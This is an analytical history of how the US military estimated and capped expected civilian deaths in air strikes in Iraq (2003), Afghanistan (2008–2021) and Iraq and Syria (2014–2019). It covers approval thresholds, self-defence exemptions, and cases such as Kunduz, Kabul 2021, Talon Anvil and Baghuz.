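Garlasco gave the fullest account of what happened before a request went to the Secretary of Defense. He told Weizman, in *Forensic architecture*, that about 300 targets had estimates above thirty civilian deaths in January 2003, when staff were finalising the target lists. The Air Force then changed the angles of attack, the fuzes and the weight of the bombs, and "got that number down to about twenty-five".

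The figure of 25 fits the Central Command official's 24 to 28, but Garlasco is the only source for the 300. The official also described the process a little differently, saying planners had "mitigated" many of the high-estimate aimpoints and thrown out many others. Dropped targets therefore probably account for some of the fall from 300 to 25.

A Pentagon briefing shows that the reworking Garlasco recalled was official practice. *Targeting and Collateral Damage*, a set of slides dated 5 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, uses the example of a military headquarters with civilian housing inside the largest area the attacking weapons could affect. The first assessment of collateral damage is "high". Staff can then use smaller weapons, different fuzes, other aimpoints or limited angles of attack, or wait until few people are in the buildings, and the assessment drops to "low".

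New software gave some of these changes a larger effect on the estimate. The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) described a program that the military had approved about two months earlier. Planners had previously drawn a circle around the target, but Bugsplat produced an irregular shape, like a squashed insect, for a particular type and size of bomb. According to *BUGSPLAT" PREDICTS BOMBS' IMPACT* (2003), a Military.com item that relayed the Washington Post, it also allowed for the terrain and the height of the aircraft. Because the shape is lopsided, turning the aircraft's approach by 90 degrees can take an apartment block out of the estimated danger area, which the same turn could not do with a circle.

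Weizman dates the program to the air campaign over Serbia and says the military later renamed it FastCD, for "fast collateral damage". The newspaper reports from 2003 describe it as new. An earlier version may have existed, but those reports are closer to the event. Weizman lists inputs such as a building's size and materials, the steel in its frame, the glass in its front, and the number of people likely to be inside at different hours.

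Whether this process saved lives or only lowered the estimates depends on what staff changed. On This American Life, Garlasco described an Iraqi division that had taken over a convention centre in Baghdad, across the street from a hospital. The planners thought they needed 2,000-pound bombs, whose normal radius would have covered the hospital. They kept the bombs but chose an angle that would push debris away from the hospital, and used penetrating warheads and delayed fuzes so that the convention centre would collapse in on itself. When Garlasco visited after the war, the only damage the hospital's director and staff showed him was a few broken windows. This is Garlasco's account of his own work, but each of those changes alters where the blast and fragments go, so the harm should have fallen along with the estimate.

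Other evidence is consistent with Garlasco's account for strikes that staff had prepared in advance. Human Rights Watch investigated in Iraq for a month and found that in most cases the bombing had done little harm to civilians. It credited night attacks, penetrating bombs, delayed fuzes and carefully chosen angles of attack. Garlasco had joined the organisation by then and helped to write the report, so it isn't a fully independent check on his account, although it is harshly critical of strikes that he had helped to plan.

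Nobody can say how large the reduction was. After the Kosovo war, the military had sent Garlasco to measure how often bombs hit and destroyed their targets, but never asked him to compare the casualty estimates with the number of people who died. If the model was wrong, an estimated drop from 40 deaths to 25 might really have been a drop from 60 to 35, or from 10 to 6. Neither Garlasco nor the Central Command officials described anyone lowering an occupancy figure just to avoid asking Rumsfeld, but no later check would have caught it if someone had.

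The limit also gave planners a specific reason to bring an estimate down to 29, but not to lower it further. Garlasco told CBS News that a strike on Saddam Hussein expected to kill up to 29 people was "not a problem". He was describing who had to approve it, but the phrase suggests how easily staff could take the number for an allowance. The rule probably only added extra effort on the few hundred targets where the estimate was highest. Weizman argues that without a limit the military would have dropped a bomb big enough to flatten the building and everything around it. That seems too strong, because the law would still have applied, and pilots bombed at night and used delayed fuzes as general practice, not just on targets near the threshold.

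### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The strikes that killed the most civilians in the air war were probably not the ones Rumsfeld approved under this rule. American aircraft and missiles made 50 attacks on Saddam Hussein and other senior Iraqis, and killed none of the men they were aiming at. This doesn't depend on Garlasco. Human Rights Watch took the total of 50 from an Air Force summary of the war, and Dawn's *US air strikes on Iraq failed, says paper* relayed a New York Times report of June 2004 in which current and former officials said that all had been unsuccessful. (These 50 are a different set from the "more than 50" high-estimate strikes in Gordon's report, though the similar numbers invite confusion.)

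Human Rights Watch researchers investigated four of the attacks on the ground and found 42 civilians dead:

| Place and date | Intended target | What hit it | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs and up to 40 cruise missiles | 1 (and 14 wounded) |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid, "Chemical Ali" | Probably a 500-pound bomb, after another missed | 17 |
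| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein and perhaps his sons | Four 2,000-pound bombs | About 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, about 8 April | Watban, Saddam Hussein's half-brother | Two bombs | 6 |

The real total was higher. Garlasco told Weizman that he had been involved in killing about 250 civilians in Iraq, and told CBS News that the leadership strikes had killed "a couple of hundred civilians at least". He is the only source for a total of that size. Human Rights Watch also recorded six deaths at al-Shatra and 43 at al-Rashidiyya, a town north of Baghdad, in attacks that appeared to target leaders, though it couldn't confirm the targets. With the 42, that makes 91 documented deaths.

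Every toll in the table is below thirty. The investigators thought the planners of the Basra strike had apparently accepted a high level of civilian harm because they valued al-Majid's death so highly. The bomb struck at about 5:20 in the morning. Night attacks protect people in streets and offices, but this was a residential district and the neighbours were at home. Seven members of one family died on one side of the house, and ten members of another family died on the other. Garlasco had watched the strike on a live drone feed in the Pentagon, where he and his colleagues cheered. About three weeks later he stood in the crater with a 70-year-old man who had lost his family. He said on This American Life that this was a strike "where we did everything right". Al-Majid was not at the house, and the American aircraft had probably used the smallest guided bomb available.

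A collateral damage estimate does not account for whether the target is at home, which is what planners most often got wrong in these strikes. They located some of the leaders by intercepting satellite phones, which reported positions accurate only to within 100 metres, according to the manufacturer. A circle of that radius covers 31,400 square metres, enough for many houses. The bombs that fell on al-Mansur had a published accuracy of 13 metres and landed where the planners intended, but the planners had chosen the wrong place.

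Haste also weakened the estimates on which the rule depended. At al-Mansur, the explosion came 45 minutes after the report that Saddam Hussein might be in the building. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left staff about half an hour to interpret the intelligence, prepare the attack and get a decision from Central Command. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that staff had not made an adequate casualty estimate in that time, and a department source said the same of some of the other leadership strikes.

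The rule may not have covered these strikes. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet relaying the New York Times, officials said the limit of thirty did not apply to attacks on "high-value" leaders. But Garlasco, who planned such attacks, used Saddam Hussein as his example of how it did apply. Weizman accepts Garlasco's version and writes that all fifty strikes stayed under the permitted number, but Human Rights Watch had studied only four in detail, which is not enough to support that claim. The rule did little to bring the strikes to Rumsfeld, whether they were exempt, as the officials said, or planners kept them below the limit, as Garlasco said. Rumsfeld may still have known of them by other routes.

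The limit also applied to each strike separately. Fifty strikes with an estimate of 29 deaths each would have meant 1,450 expected deaths, and none would have needed the Secretary of Defense's approval. The four strikes at al-Rashidiyya killed 43 people, an average of about eleven each. A general who approves the fortieth strike on a leader ought to know that the first 39 failed, because those failures make the military advantage he can reasonably expect much smaller than it looked at the start. A casualty estimate doesn't include that information. The military's assessments of past strikes should have supplied it, but a senior Central Command official called that process "broken" and said it could not keep up with the fighting. Human Rights Watch concluded that the armed forces should stop air strikes on leaders until they had fixed the intelligence and the targeting.

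### The Pentagon's position

American officials promised before the war that precision would keep civilian deaths lower than ever. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say* compared this with an estimated 3,500 civilian deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and quoted a senior officer who added, "But there will be some." After the war, one of the Central Command officials told Human Rights Watch that the Air Force had reviewed strikes for civilian harm "with excruciating pain". He said staff had estimated the harm from striking every preplanned target months before the invasion, and had made quick estimates even for targets that appeared during the fighting. His claim about quick estimates contradicts the Defense Department source's account of the leadership strikes.

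Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff said in April 2003 that strikes on fleeting targets still got a legal review, though a much faster one, and that the military investigated every case of possible unintended harm and corrected its errors as it went. The record is consistent with the fast reviews, but there is less evidence of corrections in the leadership campaign, which continued until fifty strikes had failed. One military leader defended those strikes even after the civilian deaths became public, saying they had "demonstrated U.S. resolve and capabilities". That is a poor answer to a proportionality objection, because the law requires a concrete and direct military advantage.

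The military refused to talk on the record to This American Life about civilian casualties. Off the record, officers said they didn't count the dead because counting was not their job and could distract them from winning, and because nobody would believe their figures. The second reason has some force against publishing figures, but it doesn't explain why the military could not have counted privately to test its own model.

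It is unclear how long the limit of thirty lasted. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduced a written question asking whether the sign-off rule still applied in Afghanistan and which officials gave approval. The question misstated the 2003 limit as 50 deaths. The reply appeared only as the word "deleted".

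## Afghanistan, 2008–2021: lower limits, and strikes that fell outside them

The orders that NATO's commanders published in Afghanistan set no numerical threshold like the thirty expected civilian deaths used in 2003. They told troops not to bomb homes unless soldiers' lives were at stake, and to find out afterwards whom they had killed. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by about two thirds in two years. Most of the remaining harm came from soldiers firing in self-defence, or in a hurry, at people they had mistaken for the enemy, and a casualty limit does little to prevent such mistakes.

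### The tactical directives

From 2007 the generals commanding the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a series of "tactical directives". These told soldiers how the commander wanted them to use the freedom left by the rules of engagement but, unlike those rules, were not legally binding. The fullest account of how the directives worked is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), also known as the Joint Civilian Casualty Study. Sarah Sewall of Harvard University directed the study. Its lead analyst was Larry Lewis, who later pressed the armed forces to check their casualty estimates against real strikes. Officers told the team about "insurgent math", the idea that an attack that killed five insurgents could turn enough people against the foreign troops to create fifteen more.

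The early directives did not stop the worst incidents. In May 2009, an air raid during a long firefight in the village of Garani, in Farah province, killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). United States Central Command investigated and found the strikes lawful, but recommended that forces put avoiding civilian casualties first unless they faced a direct or imminent threat. General Stanley McChrystal took over ISAF on 15 June and issued his own directive on 1 July.

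McChrystal allowed aircraft and artillery to fire on residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". The released text, in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, omits those conditions for security reasons but includes the exception that commanders could still defend their troops when they had no other option. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* quotes McChrystal's reasoning that ISAF could win every fight against the Taliban and still lose the war by alienating the population.

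Two of the orders in this series, which Bagshaw compiled, bear directly on the collateral damage estimate. Troops had to treat any bombardment before a ground assault as a planned strike, with advance approval and a formal estimate. Before anyone fired, the commander approving the strike had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could not fire, except under certain conditions when his own or Afghan forces were in danger. This was in effect a cutoff value of zero, though the commander applied it by looking for civilians rather than by filling in a worksheet. The published wording of the Afghanistan orders forbade the strike, whereas in 2003 a high estimate had sent the decision to the Secretary of Defense.

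General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive a month later. CENTCOM's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) contains only the unclassified parts. In DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010), ISAF said that one change barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Tad Oelstrom, a retired American general, told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference" from McChrystal's approach, but Time magazine reported that the rules had tightened. According to Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement*, a second-hand summary of the Time report, Petraeus extended the limits on air strikes and artillery from village compounds to all buildings, and to tree-lined areas and hillsides where troops could not easily tell who was on the ground. By November 2011, ISAF was ordering its troops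 to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, and every compound a civilian building, "until otherwise apparent".

### What happened to civilian deaths

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths independently of the military. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, collected the mission's figures for the three kinds of operation in which soldiers most often had to guess a stranger's intentions. The figures cover international and Afghan government forces together.

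| Year | Air strikes | Checkpoints, convoys and other force protection | Searches and night raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 41 | not counted |
| 2009 | 359 | 36 | 98 |
| 2010 | 171 | 45 | 80 |
| 2011 | 187 | 38 | 63 |
| 2012 | 126 | 14 | 54 |
| 2013 | 118 | 31 | 37 |

Deaths from air strikes fell by 69% between 2008 and 2010, while the foreign force was growing. Using the military's own data, the U.S. Department of Defense team also found about half as many civilian casualties from the air in the first six months of 2010 as in the same months of 2009. It compared the same months to allow for the winter lull in fighting. Casualties from jets and other fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops fell by 73%. Those from helicopters fell by only 30%, mainly because a single attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province in February 2010 killed 23 civilians and wounded 12.

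The new wording probably explains little of this. The team found few differences between the 2009 directive and those of 2008, and concluded that McChrystal's constant attention to civilian casualties was probably the biggest cause of the change. He raised the subject in his daily briefings and questioned his officers about it. "Directives only get you so far," he told the researchers. Written limits had existed for two years before a commander convinced his subordinates that he meant them. *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of the war, argues that the American military tried seriously to reduce deaths from air strikes only when its doctrine stressed winning over the population, and that outside pressure for accountability had little immediate effect. If so, there is no reason to expect the same restraint in a war where the population's support matters less to the generals.

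The targets also changed. Between 2007 and mid-2009, most American air attacks that harmed civilians hit compounds or places beside them. These attacks killed ten civilians and wounded four on average, while the rest killed one on average and wounded none. After mid-2009, American air attacks that harmed civilians were usually aimed at individuals and vehicles. Marines in the south told the researchers that bombing a compound had been their preferred option before the directive and was now their last.

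The total harm that ISAF caused to civilians stayed roughly level at first, through 2009 and the first half of 2010, because more civilians were being shot at checkpoints and beside convoys as air casualties fell. Troop numbers and fighting had increased, so a level total still meant fewer casualties per soldier. But shootings over perceived threats, such as a car that failed to stop, had become the largest source of harm, and soldiers made no casualty estimate before them. In a review of 43 such incidents from early 2010, the civilians had clearly shown hostile intent at the outset in only four.

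### Moving the decision up

In close air support, where aircraft help troops in a fight, the ground commander normally has the authority to release weapons, but some units took that authority away. One Army brigade required an officer in an operations centre, at least a major, to clear every bomb and missile, which moved all these decisions to battalion level or above.

The U.S. Department of Defense team recorded how this could go wrong. A soldier directing aircraft against a compound had dropped several 500-pound bombs without the effect he wanted, so he asked whether the aircraft had a 2,000-pound bomb, which it did. Staff watching from the operations centre shouted excitedly because this solved a problem they had been working on. The operations officer, who hadn't been following the attack, mistook the shouting for over-aggressiveness and ordered another 500-pound bomb. His order may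 have spared somebody or prolonged the fight, but he knew less about the situation than the soldier he overruled.

The case for approval tiers depends on higher-ranking commanders having better information, which they do not always have. The researchers preferred a method that American forces had used in Sadr City, Baghdad, in 2008. Higher headquarters there gave surveillance and other resources to the lowest unit capable of the task and let it make the final decision.

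Restrictions also grew as they passed down the chain of command. In one village, elders helped troops confirm by telephone that the residents of a compound held by insurgents had fled. The unit attacked, believing that it was breaking the directive, when it was following it exactly. Soldiers caught in an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009 blamed the directive for their lack of air support, but investigators traced the failure to a breakdown in communications at a higher headquarters. Some commanders said that local people had urged them to attack and that their superiors had refused permission for fear of civilian deaths. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the Joint Staff, Lewis nevertheless found no apparent harm to the mission and no rise in casualties among ISAF's own troops.

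### Strikes without a full estimate

Planned strikes went through the full estimate. The American law professor Gregory McNeal defended drone strikes on named individuals on this ground, arguing that because they are planned in advance, they must pass the military's "rigorous collateral damage methodology". But most civilian casualties in Afghanistan came from unplanned uses of force, the U.S. Department of Defense team found, so the strikes McNeal defended were not the main problem, even if he is right about the rigour. The team also found that most air attacks that harmed civilians supported a commander on the ground. In close air support, the ground commander decides and the pilot's only discretion is to refuse. Human Rights Watch had recommended that American aircraft carry out no strike for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers already in a fight, without an adequate estimate.

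Self-defence widened the gap, because American soldiers could claim it more easily than their allies. When ISAF's other members saw signs of hostile intent but were not in immediate danger, they had to confirm that a strike raised no concerns about collateral damage. The American standing rules permitted self-defence against an "imminent" threat, and defined imminent as "not necessarily" immediate or instantaneous. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic called this dangerously broad, and the Pentagon's own researchers agreed that in practice it exempted American troops from ISAF's stricter requirements. A Canadian patrol and an American one could watch the same man digging beside the same road, and only the Canadians would have to check who else was nearby before firing. (American forces would also lean on self-defence against Islamic State.)

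### Mistaken identity

In 2013 Lewis distinguished between attacks on a real enemy that also hit nearby civilians and deliberate attacks on civilians mistaken for the enemy. The distinction matters for any rule based on a casualty estimate. The armed forces had put great effort into preventing collateral damage, but misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. It often happened in self-defence, when somebody's behaviour looked threatening. Farmers dug near roads at night because it was cooler, and from the air they looked like men burying bombs.

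Careless wording made these errors more likely. Troops used the term "military-age male", which suggests a fighter, for any man or youth. They described a shovel as a long-barrelled weapon and anyone digging as a bomb-layer. Such reports inclined distant commanders to see a fighter. Afghan troops' local knowledge probably helped prevent civilian harm. The U.S. Department of Defense team calculated that, over four months in 2010, operations without Afghan troops were about three times as likely to harm civilians as joint ones. But the team warned that ISAF may have kept the harder missions for itself.

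A casualty estimate cannot correct the mistake of identifying civilians as enemy fighters, because it doesn't count people believed to be the enemy. The mistake also makes the military advantage look larger than it is, so a general who receives the strike request may see a target that appears valuable and an estimate of zero civilian casualties.

The evidence that misidentification, rather than wrong estimates, caused most of the harm is only as good as the military's casualty counts. According to Lawfare, McNeal described a process meant to keep the probability of serious or lethal wounds to non-combatants below 10%. Only a count made on the ground can show whether strikes met that planning standard. ISAF had reliable numbers only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, and its tracking office had a handful of staff with little training in analysis. In February 2010, McChrystal was still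 asking, without getting an answer, whether particular units caused more civilian casualties than others. Early in his command, he had defended his troops' accounts of several incidents against Afghan allegations and later had to apologise. Most troops told researchers that inspecting the site after every operation was a good goal, but that terrain, enemy activity or a shortage of surveillance sometimes made it impossible. In those cases, they said, they would know if they had harmed civilians because local people would bring the casualties to the base.

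*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), which Congress required and Lewis helped to write, found that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm, above all when bombs hit buildings. The Pentagon learned of 58% of the civilian casualties it identified worldwide between 2015 and 2017 through reports from outside the military. So a low rate of known collateral damage from planned strikes may partly reflect how rarely anyone looked. The same weakness could exaggerate the share of misidentifications, because a drone's camera can show a dead farmer on a road but not a family under a collapsed roof. Lewis's finding is probably still right for Afghanistan after 2009, where ISAF had troops on the ground and had largely stopped bombing compounds, but it is less safe to apply to a war fought mainly from the air.

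### Kunduz, September 2009

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river crossing near the German base at Kunduz. People gathered to take the fuel. An informant told the Germans that they were all insurgents. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered a strike, and American jets bombed the tankers early on 4 September. The U.S. Department of Defense team estimated that about 30 civilians were killed, and other counts were much higher.

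McChrystal's directive was two months old at the time of the Kunduz strike, but its strictest published limits concerned residential compounds, and the tankers were in the open. The researchers cited Kunduz to show that a strike can kill many people even when it doesn't target a house. The strike's classification also mattered. In October, ISAF redefined "troops in contact" to stop forces from misapplying self-defence criteria, a change the researchers attributed to Kunduz. This implies that the old definition was loose enough to cover a strike on people who were not attacking anyone.

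A casualty limit would have made no difference here, because if everyone at the river was an insurgent, the expected number of civilian deaths was zero. A senior officer with more time might have asked how one informant could vouch for a whole crowd in the dark, but a casualty limit would not have required anyone to refer the strike to him.

The presumption ISAF spelled out in 2011, that every Afghan is a civilian until otherwise apparent, could have made a difference. Under it, a crowd of dozens means an estimate of dozens of civilian casualties, and the colonel can no longer make the decision. But a commander who trusts his informant may feel that the presumption no longer applies.

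### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American drone crews followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Analysts interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded into the car as preparations for another attack by Islamic State. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, the drone crews fired one missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

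Central Command announced a self-defence strike and said that large secondary explosions indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. Reporters then visited the house and traced Ahmadi's movements that day. On 17 September, the Pentagon admitted the strike had been a mistake.

The misidentification of Ahmadi took him out of the count of civilians and made killing him seem highly valuable, since a car bomb at the crowded airport could have killed hundreds. A commander who believed the threat was real might lawfully have accepted several bystander deaths. Sending the request to a more senior officer would have changed little unless that officer doubted the identification, and the fear of an imminent bomb left little time to question it.

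The other nine people killed were not targets, and a casualty estimate is supposed to include such victims. But analysts can count only people they have seen or have reason to expect. An estimate for a car on an open road is out of date once the car turns into a family's courtyard. ISAF's 2011 directive had required troops to presume that civilians were present wherever there was evidence of human habitation. Under that presumption, the courtyard alone would have raised the estimate above zero, even if no one watching the video had noticed a child.

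## Iraq and Syria, 2014–2019: authority moves down and strikes are called self-defence

From August 2014 an American-led coalition bombed Islamic State, the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. For most targets the cutoff value was initially zero, and only the commander of Central Command could accept a risk to civilians. The cutoff later rose. By early 2017 approval authority had moved down to the general running the campaign and then to a brigadier general in northern Iraq. The New York Times reported in 2021 that a small secret unit in Syria had avoided these approval levels by describing nearly all its strikes as self-defence.

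### A cutoff of zero

On 13 March 2015 an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq. Two cars had parked there, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the drivers had got out and talked to the fighters for about 40 minutes while other cars passed through. Staff watching from the coalition's air operations centre decided that the two cars were also Islamic State targets. Four people left the vehicles after the aircraft opened fire. In U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command completes Iraq civilian casualty investigation* (2015), the military accepted that the attack had probably killed four civilians.

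The investigators recorded the limit in force as "NCV = 0". *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* (BuzzFeed News) described the strike as a violation of that limit. But the staff believed that both cars belonged to the enemy, so they presumably predicted no civilian deaths. As at Kunduz in 2009, the casualty limit gave them no reason to ask a more senior officer.

The military learned of the deaths when an Iraqi woman wrote asking to be paid for her car, which a friend had been driving, and the American embassy forwarded her letter. The Pentagon later released army officers' emails about her request, along with CAOC (2016), a second review of the strike by the Combined Air Operations Center. In the emails, the officers gave the official result of the strike as four enemy fighters killed and a guard shack and two vehicles hit. One wrote that the air operations centre knew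 of the allegation but would not look into it until somebody formally reported it.

In June 2016 the Washington Post reported that up to eleven people had died: six in the woman's car, and the driver, wife and three children of an Iraqi police officer in the other. Staff at the air operations centre reviewed the video again and saw three people near the vehicles during the first burst of gunfire and five during the second. CAOC concluded that eleven might be correct, that nobody could prove or disprove it, and that more investigation would not help. Its staff had also searched Facebook, Twitter and the websites of groups that record civilian deaths, and had found no other allegation about the strike, so such searches can apparently miss the deaths of a whole family.

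Woods (2015), writing for Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, noted that the Hatra strike was only the second in which the coalition had admitted killing civilians. By then the coalition had carried out more than 5,400 strikes in Iraq alone.

Many officers disliked the zero cutoff for the opposite reason, because it stopped them from hitting lawful targets. A retired officer told Military Times that soon after the bombing reached Syria, commanders had located the seven buildings Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa, its Syrian capital, but left them alone because civilians lived too close. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, told Defense Daily that the zero cutoff went far beyond what the law requires and gave the enemy time to commit more atrocities. A former senior official warned BuzzFeed News that publicly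 announcing a limit of zero teaches fighters never to travel without a woman and a child in the car. All three objections have some force, and the last one also suggests that the limit could endanger civilians.

### Higher values and lower ranks

Officers could ask for permission to exceed zero. Peter Gersten, deputy commander for operations and intelligence of the task force that ran the campaign, told Defense Daily that he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to ask for a value of 15. Gersten said Austin told him to do what he saw best, and gave that answer "100 times out of 100".

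Donald Rumsfeld had also approved every request in 2003, and staff may have dropped doubtful strikes before asking him or Austin. But Gersten took Austin's answer to mean that he, Gersten, should make the proportionality judgement, and he did not describe Austin as checking the estimate.

The coalition then formalized the delegation. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that coalition spokesman Colonel Steve Warren announced that the task force commander or his deputy could now decide on strikes that might harm civilians. The Pentagon's spokesman said this made the force faster without changing its standards. Military Times dates the change to autumn 2015, soon after Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland took over the task force.

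Six defence officials described the new arrangement to that newspaper on condition of anonymity. The cutoff now depended on the target's value and location. In several areas it was up to ten civilian casualties, and the most senior of the six said it was ten or more in pockets of heavy fighting, such as parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last a few hours. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House for approval.

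Suppose a fighter on a roof in Ramadi is firing a machine gun at Iraqi troops, and staff predict that a bomb would kill six civilians on the floors below. With a cutoff of zero, the request goes to Central Command, and the gunner may have left before the answer comes. If the commander has set the cutoff for that block at ten for the afternoon, the task force can strike at once.

Unlike a single cutoff, the sliding scale took account of military advantage, so officers could accept more expected deaths where a strike would prevent greater harm. Gersten recalled that values for individuals also varied, with 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. But whoever sets a value of ten for a city block does not yet know whether a target there will be a machine gun that has pinned down a battalion or a lone lookout. The commander still has to judge proportionality for each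 strike, and a number agreed in advance makes that easy to skip. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News about asking a special operations drone team in 2015 how they decided that too many civilians were present. A soldier answered that as long as it was under ten, "we're good to take the shot".

A value of ten was not high by the standards of earlier wars. The retired officer who spoke to Military Times remembered values of up to 26 for some targets in Iraq in 2007, and of nine in Afghanistan in 2010. BuzzFeed News gives a figure as low as one for Afghanistan in those years, but the numbers were secret and differed between operations, so both may be right. BuzzFeed News also cited reports that the general value for Iraq had risen to five.

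Accounts of when the rules loosened differ by about a year, with Defense Daily dating the change to the end of 2016, so the rules were probably loosened at least twice. In March 2017 a brigadier general at Erbil, two ranks below MacFarland, approved a strike in Mosul that killed more than 100 civilians.

Whether these delegations increased civilian deaths is disputed. In 2018 a National Defense University study group completed a review for the Joint Staff of civilian casualties from 2015 to 2017. It concluded that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". But as Just Security pointed out, the group said in a footnote that it had not tried to explain why confirmed casualties rose in those years. It is hard to rule out delegation as a cause without studying why casualties rose. The group also relied heavily on interviews, and two of its members objected that people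 who had misidentified a target would not know it. They were disputing a separate finding, that identification procedures had not meaningfully raised casualties, but the objection also applies to delegation, because officers are no better placed to see the effect of their own delegated authority.

Bombing increased at the same time. Pilots dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The death toll alone is not enough to separate the effect of the new approval rules from the effect of heavier bombing in more crowded places.

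### Talon Anvil

Even after these changes, an ordinary strike needed a casualty estimate and a commander's approval. The New York Times reported in December 2021 that Talon Anvil, a strike cell in Syria, had regularly bypassed these requirements. Its commandos watched drone video and called in aircraft. The cell worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, sometimes with fewer than 20 people, and directed thousands of bombs and missiles, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant, had the authority to order a strike, according to The Week's account of the story (*NYT*).

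The broad American rules on self-defence also allow troops to defend designated partners, which in Syria meant the local militias fighting Islamic State. If the cell judged that a group of men intended to attack one of the militias, it could skip the slower approval process. The Times reported that the cell "began claiming that nearly every strike was in self-defense", even when the target was miles from any fighting.

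According to Just Security (2021), the cell pushed Air Force analysts to report seeing weapons on the video, since a weapon could justify the strike. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's leaders and its inspector general. EA WorldView, also summarising the Times, adds that some pilots refused to drop bombs in crowded areas and that some of the cell's own members declined to take part in some strikes.

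Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed air strikes in these wars, disputed most of this in *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. He knows the work and also has a reputation to defend. He wrote that enlisted soldiers had never held final approval authority in any strike cell, because a senior officer always approved the strike or delegated the decision to a subordinate commander. He also argued that every strike must pass the same tests, including positive identification and proportionality. He wrote that ordinary approval can take hours, days or weeks, which is too slow for troops in a battle.

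Bryant is right that a target can be miles away and still be an imminent threat. His examples are a column of gun trucks closing in on friendly troops, an artillery piece within range of them, and an enemy commander who is known for past attacks and is coordinating new ones. The first two fit the ordinary meaning of self-defence. But almost any active Islamic State commander was coordinating attacks, and if that makes him an imminent threat, strikes hardly ever need to go through the ordinary approval process in a war like this one. The cell could have followed the rules as Bryant reads them and still have kept most of its strikes out of the approval tiers.

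Larry Lewis, who had worked on the Pentagon's studies of Afghanistan, said that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. The difference is too large to ignore, but the figure covers more than Talon Anvil's strikes, and the coalition in Syria had few soldiers on the ground and was fighting for whole cities.

### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

The best-documented example of a self-defence claim in Syria comes from the last days of the war. By then Islamic State held only a camp at Baghuz, near the Iraqi border, where fighters lived among large numbers of women and children. Airwars's record of the incident gives two accounts of what happened on the morning of 18 March.

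Central Command said at about ten o'clock the Syrian Democratic Forces, the coalition's local partner, reported that they were under fire and in danger of being overrun. A drone followed a group of fighters through the camp. An American special forces officer looked at the footage, saw no civilians, and ordered the strike. His drone had only a standard-definition camera, and Central Command said no better camera was in the area. His unit logged the strike as self-defence.

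The Times reported that a high-definition drone was in fact overhead, sending video to the air operations centre in Qatar. Three people who had seen the video described two or three men with rifles near a crowd, not the 16 fighters Central Command counted, and said the men did not seem to be fighting anyone. An American jet then bombed the crowd. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," one analyst typed. An officer who worked at the Air Force command in Qatar said the command had not known the strike was coming.

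The people with the clearest view of the camp therefore had no part in the decision. An ordinary request would have gone through a formal estimate, and somebody might have asked what other cameras were in the area. The self-defence claim removed that step. The task force had invoked imminent danger in the same way for many other strikes, according to the Times, as relayed by the Mossel Bay Advertiser (2021).

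The counts of the dead have varied widely:

| Who counted | Killed | Fighters | Civilians | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, March 2019 | 200 | about 40 | 160 | none |
| First American damage assessment | about 70 | not known | not known | not known |
| Central Command, November 2021 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 60 |
| General Garrett's review, May 2022 | 56 | 52 | 4 | none |

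The Observatory dated the bombing to 19 March, and its count may include other attacks. The two American counts that separate fighters from civilians agree on four civilian deaths but differ on almost everything else.

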